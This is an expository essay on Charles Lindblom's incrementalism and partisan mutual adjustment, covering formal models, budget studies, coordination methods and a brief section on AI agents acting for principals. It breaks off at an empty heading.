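# Partisan mutual adjustment and incrementalism: steering a society without a central coordinator

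## What Lindblom proposed, and what he was arguing against

Incrementalism and partisan mutual adjustment are ideas in political science about how governments and societies make decisions. Both come mainly from Charles E. Lindblom (1917–2018), an American economist and political scientist who spent most of his career at Yale University. Incrementalism is the view that policy changes, and usually ought to change, through small steps away from the policy already in force. Partisan mutual adjustment is Lindblom's name for the coordination that arises when many decision makers respond to one another, bargain or apply pressure, with nobody in charge of the whole. He called these decision makers partisans because each pursues its own aims, or its own view of the public good, and has no duty to serve an agreed common purpose. A ministry, a trade union or a single senator can be a partisan.

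Both ideas address the problem that a society has to direct itself although nobody in it understands the whole. Ted Kolderie, a local policy writer, heard Lindblom speak about this in Minnesota in May 1983. According to his account, *Two Different Ways of Doing Something* (Kolderie, 1983), Lindblom said that in complex situations people can never be more than partly informed or partly right, and that it is "a serious delusion to believe otherwise". Most writers on government in the 1950s had instead concluded that decision makers who understood too little should analyse more.

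### The administrator and the inflation problem

Lindblom's most famous article, *The science of "muddling" through* (1959), begins with an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. To be thorough, the administrator would first list every value that inflation affects, in order of importance, such as full employment, reasonable business profits, the safety of small savings, and the avoidance of a stock market crash. The administrator would then find out how much of each value people would trade for how much of every other. The next step would be to list all possible policies, from abolishing prices and markets to removing every public control, and use economic theory to work out how those hypothetical economies would behave. Finally, the administrator would compare all the policies and pick the one that yields the most value.

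Lindblom knew that nobody does this. A real administrator aims, perhaps without thinking about it, to keep prices stable, lets a few other goals such as full employment complicate that aim, and ignores the rest. They then look at the handful of policies that come to mind, most of them close to present policy, and guess their effects from past experience.

Lindblom called the thorough procedure the root method because it starts again from fundamentals every time, and the everyday procedure the branch method because it grows out of the current situation. The root method is now usually called synoptic analysis, which means ranking all the values and comparing all the options and consequences before choosing.

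Economists did defend this ideal. Two years later, in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) collected norms for the American federal budget from one of them, Arthur Smithies. Under these norms, officials should define objectives explicitly, treat policies as means to those objectives, and make final spending decisions only once every claim is in, and Congress should review the budget as a whole. Congress did very little of this. It passed separate appropriations bills, each subcommittee reviewed its own part, and no formal procedure tied spending to revenue. Economists considered these practices defects, but Lindblom objected that they had never shown any harm. They had only observed that Congress did not act like a sensible person solving a small problem, and he doubted that small problems were a good guide to large ones.

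Lindblom begins his case against the synoptic ideal by arguing that the task is too large. The federal budget document then ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings behind it, and a reader who mastered all of that would still need to know a great deal about the economy and the wishes of citizens. Lindblom thought some problems lie so far beyond human intellect and available information that a person would do better to flip a coin. He pointed out that people do not choose a spouse or an occupation by comprehensive comparison either, and said he had not tried to. His argument reflects the idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people have limited information and limited power to calculate, so a workable method of deciding has to fit those limits. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of decision research, had already built a model on this idea, in which a decision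 maker looks for a satisfactory option rather than the best one.

Lindblom granted that dividing up the work helps, and that without it even the small budgets of earlier decades would have been unmanageable. But somebody at the top still has to fit the pieces together. The sensible way to divide the work changes with conditions, subordinates distort what they report upwards, and every subdivision develops its own goals.

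Disagreement about values does more damage to the ideal, I would argue the most, because further analysis does not remove it.

Lindblom thought the majority's values could not settle the matter, because elections do not show what those values are. Someone who votes for the winning candidate may dislike that candidate's foreign policy, and campaigns never touch most budget questions. People also disagree over whether a majority should prevail when a minority cares far more about the outcome. They do not even agree on which policies are goals and which are means. One legislator wants a tax cut for its own sake, while another sees it as one of several ways to reach full employment. A government that made them agree on which it was before voting would get no tax policy.

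Administrators also have limited time and money for analysis, which Lindblom thought made the thorough method even more absurd. He twice quoted Charles Hitch, head of economics at the RAND Corporation, on the mathematical planning methods then in fashion. Hitch thought such models could capture most of what matters for traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but only an almost trivial share of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision.

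In *Incrementalism*, the political scientist Bendor (2015) judged that the evidence for this critique's two foundations, the mental limits of individuals and the effect of conflicting preferences on policy, had grown stronger since 1959. A current AI model can read a 2,000-page budget in minutes, which somewhat weakens the point about reading and remembering. But the two legislators may still disagree about their tax cut after reading the same perfect analysis, because they want different things.

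### Two answers

If thorough analysis is out of reach, policymakers can move in small steps. They can predict the effects of a policy that differs only slightly from the present one because they have already seen something like it at work. Small steps also ease disagreements over values. For example, legislators can agree on a sales tax even if they want it for different reasons.

The other answer is to let partisans look after the interests their rivals neglect. Lindblom (1959) wrote that almost every interest had its watchdog, and he used the distribution of income as an example. No part of the American government took a comprehensive view of it, yet a policy evolved from the dealings of farm groups, unions, school boards, tax authorities and the agencies for housing, health and highways.

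His 1961 chapter gives a fuller example. A president and a few advisers agree on a much larger highway programme to strengthen defence, reduce congestion and promote economic development. They ignore road deaths, the profits of existing toll roads and the homes in the way, among other things. In Congress, representatives of the states and the toll-road authorities raise some of these neglected concerns. Other groups wait and press the officials who carry out the programme. Years later, churchmen notice that too many people spend Sunday driving and look for ways to win them back, without needing to know that the highways caused the problem. Lindblom concluded that decisions can be rational as a whole even if each decision maker ignores important values, as long as someone else attends to those values.

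The example also shows a weakness in mutual adjustment. Although churches can win back a congregation after ten years, the owner of a demolished house cannot get it back by objecting later. Lindblom conceded in 1959 that one agency might destroy a value before another could act to protect it, but he argued that any form of organisation, including central planning, runs this risk.

In these early writings the two answers support each other. A decision maker who simplifies by caring about only a few values becomes a partisan, and partisans find it easier to anticipate and repair one another's moves when the moves are small. Lindblom separated the two ideas explicitly in a 1979 article, "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through". Either can exist without the other, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. A dictator who raises one tax by a point each year is taking small steps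 with little or no mutual adjustment. Mutual adjustment can also produce a very large change, as when independent states bargain their way to a common currency.

Lindblom's career helps to explain why he saw politics this way. *In Memoriam* (2018), the American Political Science Association's obituary, follows him from a small Californian town, where his family's grocery went bankrupt in the Depression, to an economics degree at Stanford and a teaching post at the University of Minnesota. The university fired him because his interest in market socialism, the idea that a socialist economy could run on markets, made him look dangerous. Yale's economists also found him too unorthodox. He got tenure there through the political science department, after he and Robert Dahl wrote *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953), which compares markets, hierarchy, bargaining and democracy as ways of coordinating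 people.

The 1959 article came next. *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), written with the philosopher David Braybrooke, set out disjointed incrementalism, a method of analysis in which a decision maker compares a few options close to present policy, tries one, corrects it, and leaves other participants to deal with its other effects. *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965) gives the full account of partisan mutual adjustment. *Politics and Markets* (1977) compares whole political systems, and by then Lindblom had come to think that business held a privileged position in the bargaining. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books highlighted his view that communism rests on great optimism about intellectual analysis and control, which is the synoptic ideal applied to a whole state.

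### Coordination without a coordinator

Lindblom needed a definition of coordination that did not assume a coordinator. In 1965 he defined a set of decisions as coordinated, roughly, if people have adjusted them so that the harm any one decision does to the others is "to a degree and in some frequency avoided, reduced, counterbalanced, or outweighed". Peters (2018), in *The challenge of policy coordination*, treats this definition as standard and gives a good example of decisions that were not coordinated. After the attacks of September 2001, the new Department of Homeland Security decided that Americans needed passports to travel to Canada and Mexico, but it did not tell the State Department, which then had to issue millions of them.

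The phrase "to a degree and in some frequency" leaves room for many failures, but the definition's last word, "outweighed", sets a harder standard. Peters takes the definition to mean that organisations consider one another's decisions and try to avoid conflict. The political scientists Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, noticed that harm may also be outweighed. On their reading, optimal coordination follows the economist Nicholas Kaldor's test, by which a measure is worth taking whenever its total benefits exceed its total harms. Partisans could meet Peters's version by keeping out of each other's way, but to meet Kaldor's they would also have to find the projects that hurt somebody and are still worth doing, which is a lot to expect of people who look after their own interests.

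Lindblom held that people can coordinate without a coordinator, a dominant common purpose, or rules that fully prescribe how they deal with one another. His everyday example is a busy pavement, where people walk quickly towards each other and pass without injury, though no officer directs them. One is late for a train and another is looking for lunch, so they share no purpose beyond not colliding. They may have a custom of keeping to one side, but they still work out most of the swerving themselves.

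Lindblom distinguished mutual adjustment from decentralisation, which still implies a centre that hands out tasks. In the 1983 talk he suggested that people overlook this kind of coordination because they can picture perfect central control but not perfect mutual adjustment. They therefore come to assume that central control must be better, even though neither can exist in perfect form.

That argument shows only that mutual adjustment and central coordination deserve a fair comparison, and Lindblom claimed no more for it. He told the same audience that he was not asserting the opposite of what the centralisers believed. In his 1961 chapter he offered his main claims as hypotheses, asked for research into when each method does better, and admitted that mutual adjustment under some rules leads to violence, as it does between nations. He claimed that mutual adjustment is often better than central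 coordination, and that policy making is poor even at its best. In 1979 he conceded more, suggesting that the largest questions call for broad and even utopian thinking, and that small steps and mutual adjustment are better suited to secondary ones. Scharpf and Mohr think he conceded too much. They also observe that he defended both practices mainly by contrasting them with an impossible ideal, and that readers accepted his attack on the ideal far more readily than his case for the alternative.

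### Where AI agents come in

Lindblom's partisans were people and organisations, and some of those who now act for them are AI agents. EU law does not define the term, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) draws on descriptions by European bodies to describe an agent as an AI system that carries out sequences of actions across different tools and data sources to reach a goal, with little or no human involvement between steps. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that the goal belongs to someone else. This is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and, according to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), to whom its behaviour remains answerable. A company that sets an agent to haggle with suppliers, for example, is the agent's principal. An agent that does this job faithfully is almost a partisan by design, since it serves its principal's aims and is not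 asked to serve anyone else's.

An agent acting at machine speed differs from a trade union or a highway department because it acts too fast for people to judge each step before the next one happens. Lindblom considered the claim that urgent action needs central authority. He answered that if a fire alarm rang, the people in the room would not elect a chairman but would each head for the nearest door in a fairly orderly way. That is a fair answer for people who walk at about the same speed and can see one another. The churchmen in the highway example had years to notice what was happening to them, but an agent that makes hundreds of deals in a minute gives the people affected no such time.

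Lindblom's account combines several claims, so there is no single answer to whether it still holds after the change of pace. Bendor found that disjointed incrementalism has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, while its components, including local search, iterative adaptation and the distributed intelligence of many minds, thrive separately in fields such as computer science. These three correspond roughly to the first three parts below. The fourth part covers Lindblom's claims about whose values are considered.

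- Search by small steps: people find better policies by trying options close to the present one.
- Adjustment: partisans who respond to one another reduce the harm that their separate decisions cause.
- Correction: somebody notices a mistaken step in time, and has the power to undo it or make up for it.
- Representation: any value that matters to some group of people has influence somewhere in the process.

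## Small steps as a way of searching for better policy

Lindblom used the word "incremental" both for how governments change policy and for how people analyse it, and his readers often confused the two. "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979) separates them. Incremental politics is political change by small steps, whatever thinking lies behind it, while incremental analysis is a way of working out what to do. A government can change policy by small steps without analysing anything, and a cabinet can compare five minor changes to its border policy and then go to war. So the claim that small steps are a good way to search for better policy needs different evidence from the claim that policy actually changes that way.

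### What the method consists of

Lindblom also described three nested kinds of analysis. Simple incremental analysis is limited to options that differ slightly from current policy. Disjointed incrementalism adds several other shortcuts to this. Strategic analysis is the widest category, covering any thoughtfully chosen set of shortcuts for a problem too complex to analyse completely, including techniques such as operations research that people would not call muddling. A ministry that tests a drastic reform in one town is doing strategic analysis but not simple incremental analysis.

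The 1979 article lists six stratagems that together make up disjointed incrementalism. A city with too much traffic on its ten central streets might use them as follows.

1. Officials consider a few familiar options. They compare closing one street or two with closing none, and they don't consider banning private cars.
2. They weigh values and facts together. Nobody settles beforehand how many minutes of drivers' time a quiet pavement is worth. Officials look at the proposal for Mill Street, with its slower deliveries and quieter cafés, and find out what they care about by deciding whether they want it.
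3. They attend to ills before ideals. People who would never agree on what a perfect city looks like may agree that cars injure too many cyclists at one junction.
4. They proceed by trial and revised trial. The city closes Mill Street for a summer, finds that delivery vans now block the next street, and lets vans back in until ten in the morning.
5. They ignore some consequences, even important ones. Nobody at city hall works out what the closure does to a petrol station two miles away.
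6. They leave much of the analysis to other participants. The owner of the petrol station works out the damage, as do the bus company and the residents who cannot walk far, and they all complain to city hall or to a newspaper.

Lindblom thought that these stratagems support one another. Officials can safely ignore the petrol station because its owner is looking after its interests and because they will return to the question after the summer. Without these safeguards, the fifth stratagem would be negligent. Simple incremental analysis has neither, so an official who compares closing one street with closing two, chooses between them and moves on is using only the least demanding part of Lindblom's method.

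### Stopping on the wrong hill

One objection is that a search that only looks nearby can stop at a local optimum, a policy that is better than everything close to it but worse than something further away. Suppose somebody could measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how satisfied the city's people would be for each number of closed streets.

| Streets closed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
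|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 40 | 46 | 50 | 47 | 41 | 36 | 38 | 48 | 60 | 66 | 62 |

The first two closures help because those streets carried little traffic. After that, each closure pushes more cars into the streets that remain. Once most of the centre is free of cars, trams can run quickly, people come in on foot, and satisfaction climbs well past its earlier peak.

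A city that closes one street at a time goes from 40 to 46 to 50 and stops there, because a third closure would bring it down to 47. It never learns about the 66. To do better than 50, it would have to close six more streets at once, since five more would only get it to 48. The starting point also matters, because a city that began with six streets closed would reach nine by the same method.

Lindblom admitted in 1959 that his method can miss excellent policies because the chain of past steps doesn't lead to them. He argued that people who aim at completeness also leave things out, but by accident rather than by choice, unlike people who use his method. In the example, a planner could list all eleven options in a minute, but would have to guess the score for nine closures, which nobody in that city has ever seen, and could easily be wrong about the trams.

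The fact that all analysis is incomplete is a good answer to a planner who claims to have considered everything. It doesn't show that options close to current policy are the best ones to examine. A city considering street closures could compare two small changes with one much larger one, or send somebody to visit a city that has already closed nine streets. Both would fit Lindblom's category of strategic analysis. In 1964 the political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued that small steps work only where present policy is broadly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them are changing much. Lindblom replied that he would welcome a more precise account of when muddling through is defensible.

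### Bendor's model and a rival simulation

Three decades later, Bendor (1995) tried to provide a formal version in *A Model of Muddling Through*, because the informal argument had made no progress. According to a summary by the economist Steven Callander, who later built his own model, Bendor's policymakers have limited powers of reasoning. In each period they either keep the status quo or adopt a single alternative, which arrives from outside the model.

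Bendor used the model to check three of Lindblom's claims. Two of them are that it helps to make repeated attempts at the same problem, which Bendor called seriality, and to have several decision makers work on it, which is called redundancy. Both claims hold if different areas of policy don't conflict, or conflict only in certain specified ways, but they are wrong for other kinds of conflict that are just as realistic. The highway programme from Lindblom's 1961 chapter suggests how they could fail. If new roads destroy homes and new housing estates block the routes for roads, every extra attempt by the highway department or the housing department is another chance to damage what the other has built.

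Lindblom's most famous claim, that policymakers do better by searching close to the status quo, held up even worse. Bendor found that it fails in many plausible situations. A much cruder calculation than his model shows one way this can happen. Suppose half of all proposals are improvements and half are mistakes, and that officials can tell which is which 90% of the time for small changes but only 70% of the time for large ones. A small change gains or loses 1 point and a large one gains or loses 10. Officials who adopt every proposal that looks good will gain an average of 0.4 points from each small proposal and 2 points from each large one. They judge small changes better, as Lindblom said, but they gain much less from each one. Small steps would come out ahead only if officials judged large changes correctly less than 54% of the time.

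The example assumes that officials can absorb a large loss as easily as a large gain. The calculation changes if the large mistakes include demolishing neighbourhoods that nobody can rebuild.

Yayavaram and Chanda (2023), in *Decision making under high complexity*, objected that Bendor had included many of his assumptions only to keep the mathematics manageable, and that nothing in Lindblom's work corresponds to them. They used the NK model, a computer simulation that researchers on organisations had borrowed from biology. A decision in this model has N parts, each either on or off, and the value of each part depends on its own setting and on K of the others. If K is close to N, almost everything depends on everything else, and the landscape of possible decisions has many peaks, which are decisions that no single change can improve. The usual search changes one part at random and keeps the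 change only if the whole decision gets better, so it stops when it reaches any peak, as the city did at two closed streets.

Their alternative, already described in *An Algorithm to find Superior Fitness on NK Landscapes under High Complexity* (Chanda and Yayavaram, 2020), divides the parts into clusters, much like government departments. When the program considers changing one part, it checks only the effect on the other members of the same cluster. It makes the change if they do better as a group, regardless of the effect on other clusters. When the search ends, the program picks the best overall decision it found. They named this the muddling through algorithm in Lindblom's honour, and at high complexity it beat the rival methods that also assume limited powers of reasoning. They also found it a good way to bring about radical change.

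This result is a surprising defence of Lindblom. It probably arises because a cluster that ignores the harm it does elsewhere sometimes drags the whole decision downhill, through a valley that a more careful search would never enter. If so, the search gets off the small hill by ignoring some of the consequences, the stratagem that looks most irresponsible. But the simulation has an advantage over real governments, because the program records the overall value of every decision it tries and can always return to the best one. A city could do this only if someone had kept an agreed score for all those years and everything could be put back.

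Small steps can also mean gradually widening the part of a problem that people consider. Baumann and Siggelkow (2013), in *Dealing with complexity*, simulated a problem solver who considers more and more of a system, and found that widening the view in smaller steps can produce a clearly better final result. The steps don't all have to be small, as long as the larger ones come early.

How far anyone should look also depends on what makes the problem hard. *Cautious Exploitation*, a study of search in organisations, separates problems of discovery, where a good option is hard to find but easy to recognise, from problems of evaluation, where people can judge an option only by living with it for a while. According to the study, the usual advice to explore deliberately holds for problems of discovery, but problems of evaluation call for a different approach. The distinction matters for Lindblom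 because his leading example, inflation, is mostly a problem of evaluation. A finance minister can find plenty of proposals, but years after they have been tried, economists will still disagree about which of them worked.

### Voters who stop too soon

In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began to steer the economy by targeting growth in the money supply. The results were mixed, and it abandoned the policy three years later. *Searching for Good Policies* (Callander 2008) opens with this episode because it taught people a great deal about how the economy works, and cites the economist Benjamin Friedman's view that it did so because it was so radical. Lindblom's administrator, who compares a few familiar options, would never have tried such a policy.

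In Callander's model, two candidates compete in repeated elections. Each promises a policy, a point on a line from left to right. Every policy leads to some outcome, also a point on a line, but nobody knows which outcome until a government has tried the policy. The median voter, the one in the middle, has an ideal outcome of zero, and the candidates end up offering whatever this voter prefers.

Callander treats the unknown link between policy and outcome as a Brownian motion, a jagged random path around a steady trend. Voters know the trend and how much the path wanders, but they don't know the path itself. An untried policy is therefore riskier the further it is from one they have tried, which is Lindblom's argument for small steps.

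The voters dislike outcomes far from zero, and they dislike risk. Their expected loss from a policy is the square of its expected outcome plus its variance. In Callander's simulations, moving policy one unit to the right lowers the expected outcome by 1 and adds 4 to the variance. If the status quo gives an outcome of 10, keeping it costs 100. Moving policy by x units costs

(10 − x)² + 4x

which is smallest at x = 8, where it comes to 36. So voters who accept everything Lindblom said about uncertainty still want to go 80% of the way in one jump. If the status quo gives an outcome of 3, the same calculation leads to a single step of 1 unit, with a cost of 8 instead of 9. If the outcome is 2 or less, they leave the policy alone.

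The best step size depends on how bad things are and how much people have learned. While a problem is new and badly handled, the steps are large and go in one direction. Eventually a policy pushes the outcome past zero. Voters then know that a perfect policy lies somewhere between two they have already tried, and they search that gap with smaller corrections back and forth. Lindblom's advice to take small steps fits this later stage much better than the early one.

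The search can also stop at a poor outcome. The voters whose status quo gives 3 might move policy by one unit, hoping for an outcome of 2, and get 4. The best next experiment would then have an expected loss of 12, while going back to the old policy gives a loss of 9. So they go back, and because they learn nothing from repeating a known policy, they make the same choice in every later election. With these numbers, they return permanently to the old policy whenever the first experiment gives an outcome worse than 3.25, which happens about one time in four.

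These voters consider every policy on the line, not only those near the current one, and they know that a perfect one exists. They stop searching because they care only about the present period, so they won't support an experiment that mostly benefits later voters. Callander ran the simulation 10,000 times from each of ten starting points, and policy got stuck in 17% to 50% of runs, depending on where it started. Societies that began with a moderately bad outcome often ended up worse off than those that began with a terrible one, because they had less reason to try bold changes.

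Impatience can lead voters to reject a gamble that is worth taking over a longer period. Suppose a safe policy yields 5 points a year, while a gamble has a one-in-four chance of yielding 12 points a year and otherwise yields 1. The gamble averages 3.75 points in its first year, so a voter who looks one year ahead turns it down. Over ten years, a society that tries the gamble and returns to the safe policy after a year if it fails can expect 64.5 points, against 50 from the safe policy alone. The gamble is worth taking only if the society can abandon it. More patience makes Callander's voters less likely to get stuck, but they still can if they discount the future at all.

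Callander's case for bold early steps assumes that voters know which way outcomes tend to move when policy moves right, and how fast. When he made them unsure how fast outcomes move, they experimented less boldly. Lindblom's administrators often know even less, since they may disagree about whether a tax cut raises or lowers inflation. Callander also assumes that everybody observes the outcome perfectly after one period. Both assumptions favour large steps, so his model is better evidence that small steps can be wrong than that large steps are usually right.

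One of Callander's extensions bears on Lindblom's partisans. It gave the two candidates different goals and made them uncertain how voters would judge them, so they no longer offered the same policy. Early in the search this led to more experiments, because the candidate who wanted to go further was willing to do so when the median voter would have stopped. Later it could prevent experiments. If each candidate already had a tried policy to their own taste, they might keep offering those two policies for ever, leaving voters who wanted to try something in between with no candidate.

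Small steps can also make the next step harder. Li (2015) modelled policy as a pile of rules that a government adds or removes one at a time. Newer rules rest on older ones, so the government has to remove the newest first. Patching the existing rules lets it avoid a difficult overhaul, but each patch makes policy more complicated and harder to replace later, for instance with a simpler single-payer health system. In the street example, the city with two closures could still go back to none. In Li's model, the city would by then also have exemptions for vans, permits for residents and an appeals office for the permits, and it would have to remove these before it could undo the closures.

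### What survives in other fields

Twenty years after his critical model, Bendor judged the parts of Lindblom's method much more favourably than the whole. He also noted that the parts now thriving in computer science are often combined with optimisation, which belongs to the synoptic tradition. For example, a scheduling program may generate timetables by making small changes to the current one, then calculate exactly which is best. An administrator in 1959 could have generated the timetables but not done that calculation.

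In an article for Stanford's business school, Clausen (2015) describes how Bendor would use the parts separately, as a toolkit. He imagines a hospital whose patients keep missing appointments. The staff find that a reminder 24 hours ahead works better than one 72 hours ahead, which is a typical result of searching nearby. They also find that many patients have nobody to look after their children, so they borrow the idea of a drop-in crèche from exercise clubs. Adjusting the reminders would not have led them to this idea. Bendor calls it recombination, which means combining elements from different fields. Another of his tools, imitation, means finding out how others have dealt with the same problem. The city that closed two streets might learn about closing nine in this way.

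*Local search and the evolution of world models* (2023), a cognitive science paper, goes further than Bendor. It argues that human learners can improve their overall picture of the world only by making small random changes to it, or recombining its parts, and keeping what works. It compares this to biological evolution and suggests that algorithms from program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, could show how minds do it. If that is right, even a planner who wants to consider everything searches locally in their head.

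### Do budgets move in small steps?

Budgets are a good way to test whether policy moves by small steps, because governments publish them every year in numbers. In *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966), Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky compared what agencies requested with what Congress gave them from 1947 to 1963, for more than half of the American government's non-defence agencies. Simple rules fitted the figures well. In the most basic version, an agency asks for a fixed percentage of what it got last year, Congress grants a fixed percentage of the request, and the rest is random variation.

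The three expected this for reasons they took largely from Lindblom and from Wildavsky's own work on budgeting. Small changes are easier to reverse if they turn out badly, officials want stable expectations, and American institutions overlap and conflict, which pushes everyone towards compromise. In practice, people treated last year's budget as the base and expected each agency to get its fair share of any increase.

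Critics attacked the equations, the measurements and the vagueness of the word "incremental". One difficulty is that a good fit is easy to get. The defence budget will be much larger than the national parks budget next year, whatever rules officials follow, and last year's total for a single agency is nearly always a good guide to this year's. A more telling test would use the changes from year to year instead of the totals.

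In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) reasoned that if each year's budget is last year's plus an adjustment, and the adjustments reflect many separate pressures, then the changes should follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. This follows from the central limit theorem. Roughly stated, the sum of many independent influences is close to normal even if the influences themselves are not, as long as none of them dominates. If every programme tends to grow by 4% a year, as the typical American one did, the curve moves to the right but keeps its shape.

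Jones and Baumgartner pooled the inflation-adjusted annual percentage changes in American budget authority from 1947 to 2003 for all the budget office's spending categories, called subfunctions. The distribution had a tall, thin peak of very small changes, few moderate ones, and far more huge increases and cuts than a normal distribution would have. Statisticians call this shape leptokurtic. Other researchers had found it in American cities, Texas school districts, Danish local governments and the national budgets of Britain and Germany. Jones and Baumgartner concluded that "public budgeting is not incremental". The pattern fits their 1993 theory of punctuated equilibrium, which holds that policy changes little for long periods and then changes in bursts.

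#### Why the jumps happen

Jones and Baumgartner attribute the jumps to attention and friction. Governments get far more information than they can use, so policymakers focus on one indicator and neglect the others until something forces them to look. Jones and Baumgartner simulated this with five indicators, each a list of 10,000 random numbers with a skewed distribution. They measured the kurtosis of the combined indicators, which is 3 for a normal curve and rises as a distribution gets a sharper peak and fatter tails. It was 2.94 when the five indicators had equal weight, and 5.65 when one had a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each. The indicators were equally skewed in both cases, so the higher kurtosis came from the unequal weights, which represent uneven attention.

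The friction comes from institutions. In another simulation, Jones and Baumgartner, with James Stimson, fed a normally distributed signal to a government for a million periods. A strong signal got a full response and a weak one only a partial response, and whatever the government left unaddressed carried over into the next period. Problems could therefore build up, or fade if the next signal pointed the other way. Whenever friction was appreciable, the simulation produced both periods of calm and jumps. The distribution of changes in real budgets had an even sharper peak and fatter tails than the simulated one, so friction alone doesn't explain it. Jones and Baumgartner attributed the remaining gap to limited attention and bandwagons, which the simulation left out.

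Their conclusion needs some care, because they tested the shape of the distribution and ignored the size of the steps. They did this deliberately, since scholars had never agreed on how large a change must be before it stops being incremental. But their comparison bell curve has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A government whose budgets followed it would pass their test for incrementalism while changing about a third of its programmes by more than 30% every year. Lindblom wouldn't have called those small steps. Percentages also exaggerate jumps in small programmes. Growth from $1 million to $5 million, for example, counts as a rise of 400%. The real distribution, with its thin peak, fits Lindblom's description better than the bell curve does in most years, but much worse in the rest.

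The explanation is a bigger problem for Lindblom than the shape is. He let each decision maker ignore some consequences because other people would watch for those consequences. Jones and Baumgartner think the early incrementalists made perhaps only one mistake, which was to overlook attention. Their example is the American prison at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. There was plenty of information about problems there, but policymakers treated it as irrelevant until newspapers and television showed photographs of soldiers abusing prisoners. Having people raise warnings wasn't enough, because policymakers didn't attend to them. Consequences that nobody in power attends to don't go away, and the eventual correction is large.

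Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues later extended the test to other countries in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009). They found the same mixture of small changes and occasional large ones in many Western democracies, both parliamentary and presidential. In most of these countries, increases were more abrupt than cuts, and local governments had fewer large changes than national ones.

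Much of the friction in this account comes from people who can block one another, such as a Senate committee, a president with a veto or a lobby that can stall a bill. Lindblom would have counted all of them as partisans. In 1979 he complained that the many vetoes in American government made even small steps difficult and too rare. In his early writings, he treated small steps and mutual adjustment as things that naturally went together, but where every partisan can block a change, mutual adjustment may delay small steps until only a large one is enough.

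## How partisans coordinate without a coordinator

Whether partisans block one another depends a good deal on how they adjust. The people on Lindblom's busy pavement have one method, stepping aside. In *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965), he listed twelve, ranging from quietly accepting what others have done to giving them orders. Petković (2007) points out in *Kako shvatiti inkrementalizam?*, a Croatian study of Lindblom's thought, that the idea of mutual adjustment came from markets. In the preface to his book, Lindblom described himself as an economist who had taken the way buyers and sellers adjust to one another and applied it to politics.

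### Twelve methods

The list has three adaptive methods, in which a decision maker changes its own plans without trying to influence anyone else's, and nine manipulated methods, in which it tries to get a response from others. The table's examples involve a school board, which sets lesson hours, and a bus company, which sets the timetable.

| Method | What the decision maker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
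| *Adaptive* | | |
| Parametric adjustment | Takes the others' decisions as given and does what suits itself | The board fits the school day to the printed timetable |
| Deferential adjustment | Avoids knowingly harming the others | The board drops an 8.00 start because it would overcrowd the commuters' buses |
| Calculated adjustment | Mixes the two, giving some weight to the others' interests | The board chooses 8.15, which causes a little crowding |
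| *Manipulated* | | |
| Negotiation | Looks for an agreement by talking | The two hold a meeting about school hours |
| Bargaining | Exchanges threats or promises | The board offers to start at 8.30 if the company adds a stop |
| Partisan discussion | Appeals to the other side's own aims | The board points out that a later start would fill the company's empty buses |
| Compensation | Makes up for the other side's loss | The board pays for an extra driver |
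| Reciprocity | Returns a favour or calls one in | The company agrees because the board lent it a car park last winter |
| Prior decision | Decides first, so that the others have to adapt | The board announces its hours before the company prints the timetable |
| Indirect manipulation | Gets a third party to use its influence | The board asks the mayor to speak to the company |
| Unconditional manipulation | Changes the other side's situation without making an offer | The board buys minibuses, and the company loses its school passengers |
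| Authoritative prescription | Gives an order | The board tells the company when to run school buses, if the law lets it |

Scharpf and Mohr complained that the manipulated methods are an extremely mixed collection. Plain orders seem especially out of place in a book about doing without a coordinator. A possible defence is that one partisan can have authority over another on a particular matter without anyone having authority over the whole.

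Lindblom expected people to switch to another method when the first didn't work. But he accepted that only a few participants can negotiate at once. Most coordination in a large society therefore has to happen through parametric and deferential adjustment, which don't require participants to talk to each other.

### Parametric adjustment

A decision maker who uses parametric adjustment chooses what suits it best, given what the others have done or will probably do. It doesn't try to get a response from them, and it ignores how its choice will affect them. If they react, it chooses again in the same way. In his 1961 chapter, Lindblom credited a similar idea to the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had generalised it from markets. Lindblom dropped Polanyi's apparent assumption that the participants recognise a common problem and cooperate in solving it.

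People need to know very little to use this method. A bus company has to know the current situation, its own options and which of them it prefers. Unlike a player in classical game theory, it doesn't have to know what the school board wants or guess how the board will reply. Lindblom thought that hindsight could replace foresight if decisions followed one another quickly, because people could soon adapt to each decision after it was made.

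He hoped that successive corrections would bring people closer to a point where nobody needs to move again. Game theorists call such a point a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

This method suits some situations very well. Suppose the board would like lessons to start at 8.30 and the company would prefer 9.00, but both would rather agree than not. If they decide at the same moment, they may choose different hours, and if they negotiate, they may argue for months. If one simply goes first, the other has good reason to follow. Scharpf and Mohr cite Philipp Genschel's research on the committees that set international telecommunications standards. The committees overlap in both field and membership, but nobody tries to coordinate them all. Whichever committee is furthest ahead defines its standard, the others take it into account, and the standards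 fit together well.

However, an equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. Suppose ten unions can each win a 5% pay rise, and each rise adds 1% to everyone's prices. A union that asks for the rise ends up 4% better off than if it hadn't, whatever the other nine do, so it makes sense for all ten to ask. Once they all have the rise, pay is up by 5% and prices by 10%, so everyone is worse off than at the start. No union has a reason to give up its rise alone, because that would cut its members' pay by 5% and prices by only 1%.

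Scharpf and Mohr cite a real case, the inflationary spirals that competing unions have produced. Their milder example is the QWERTY keyboard, which they consider worse than the alternatives but which survives because each person adapts to what everyone else already uses.

### Deferential adjustment

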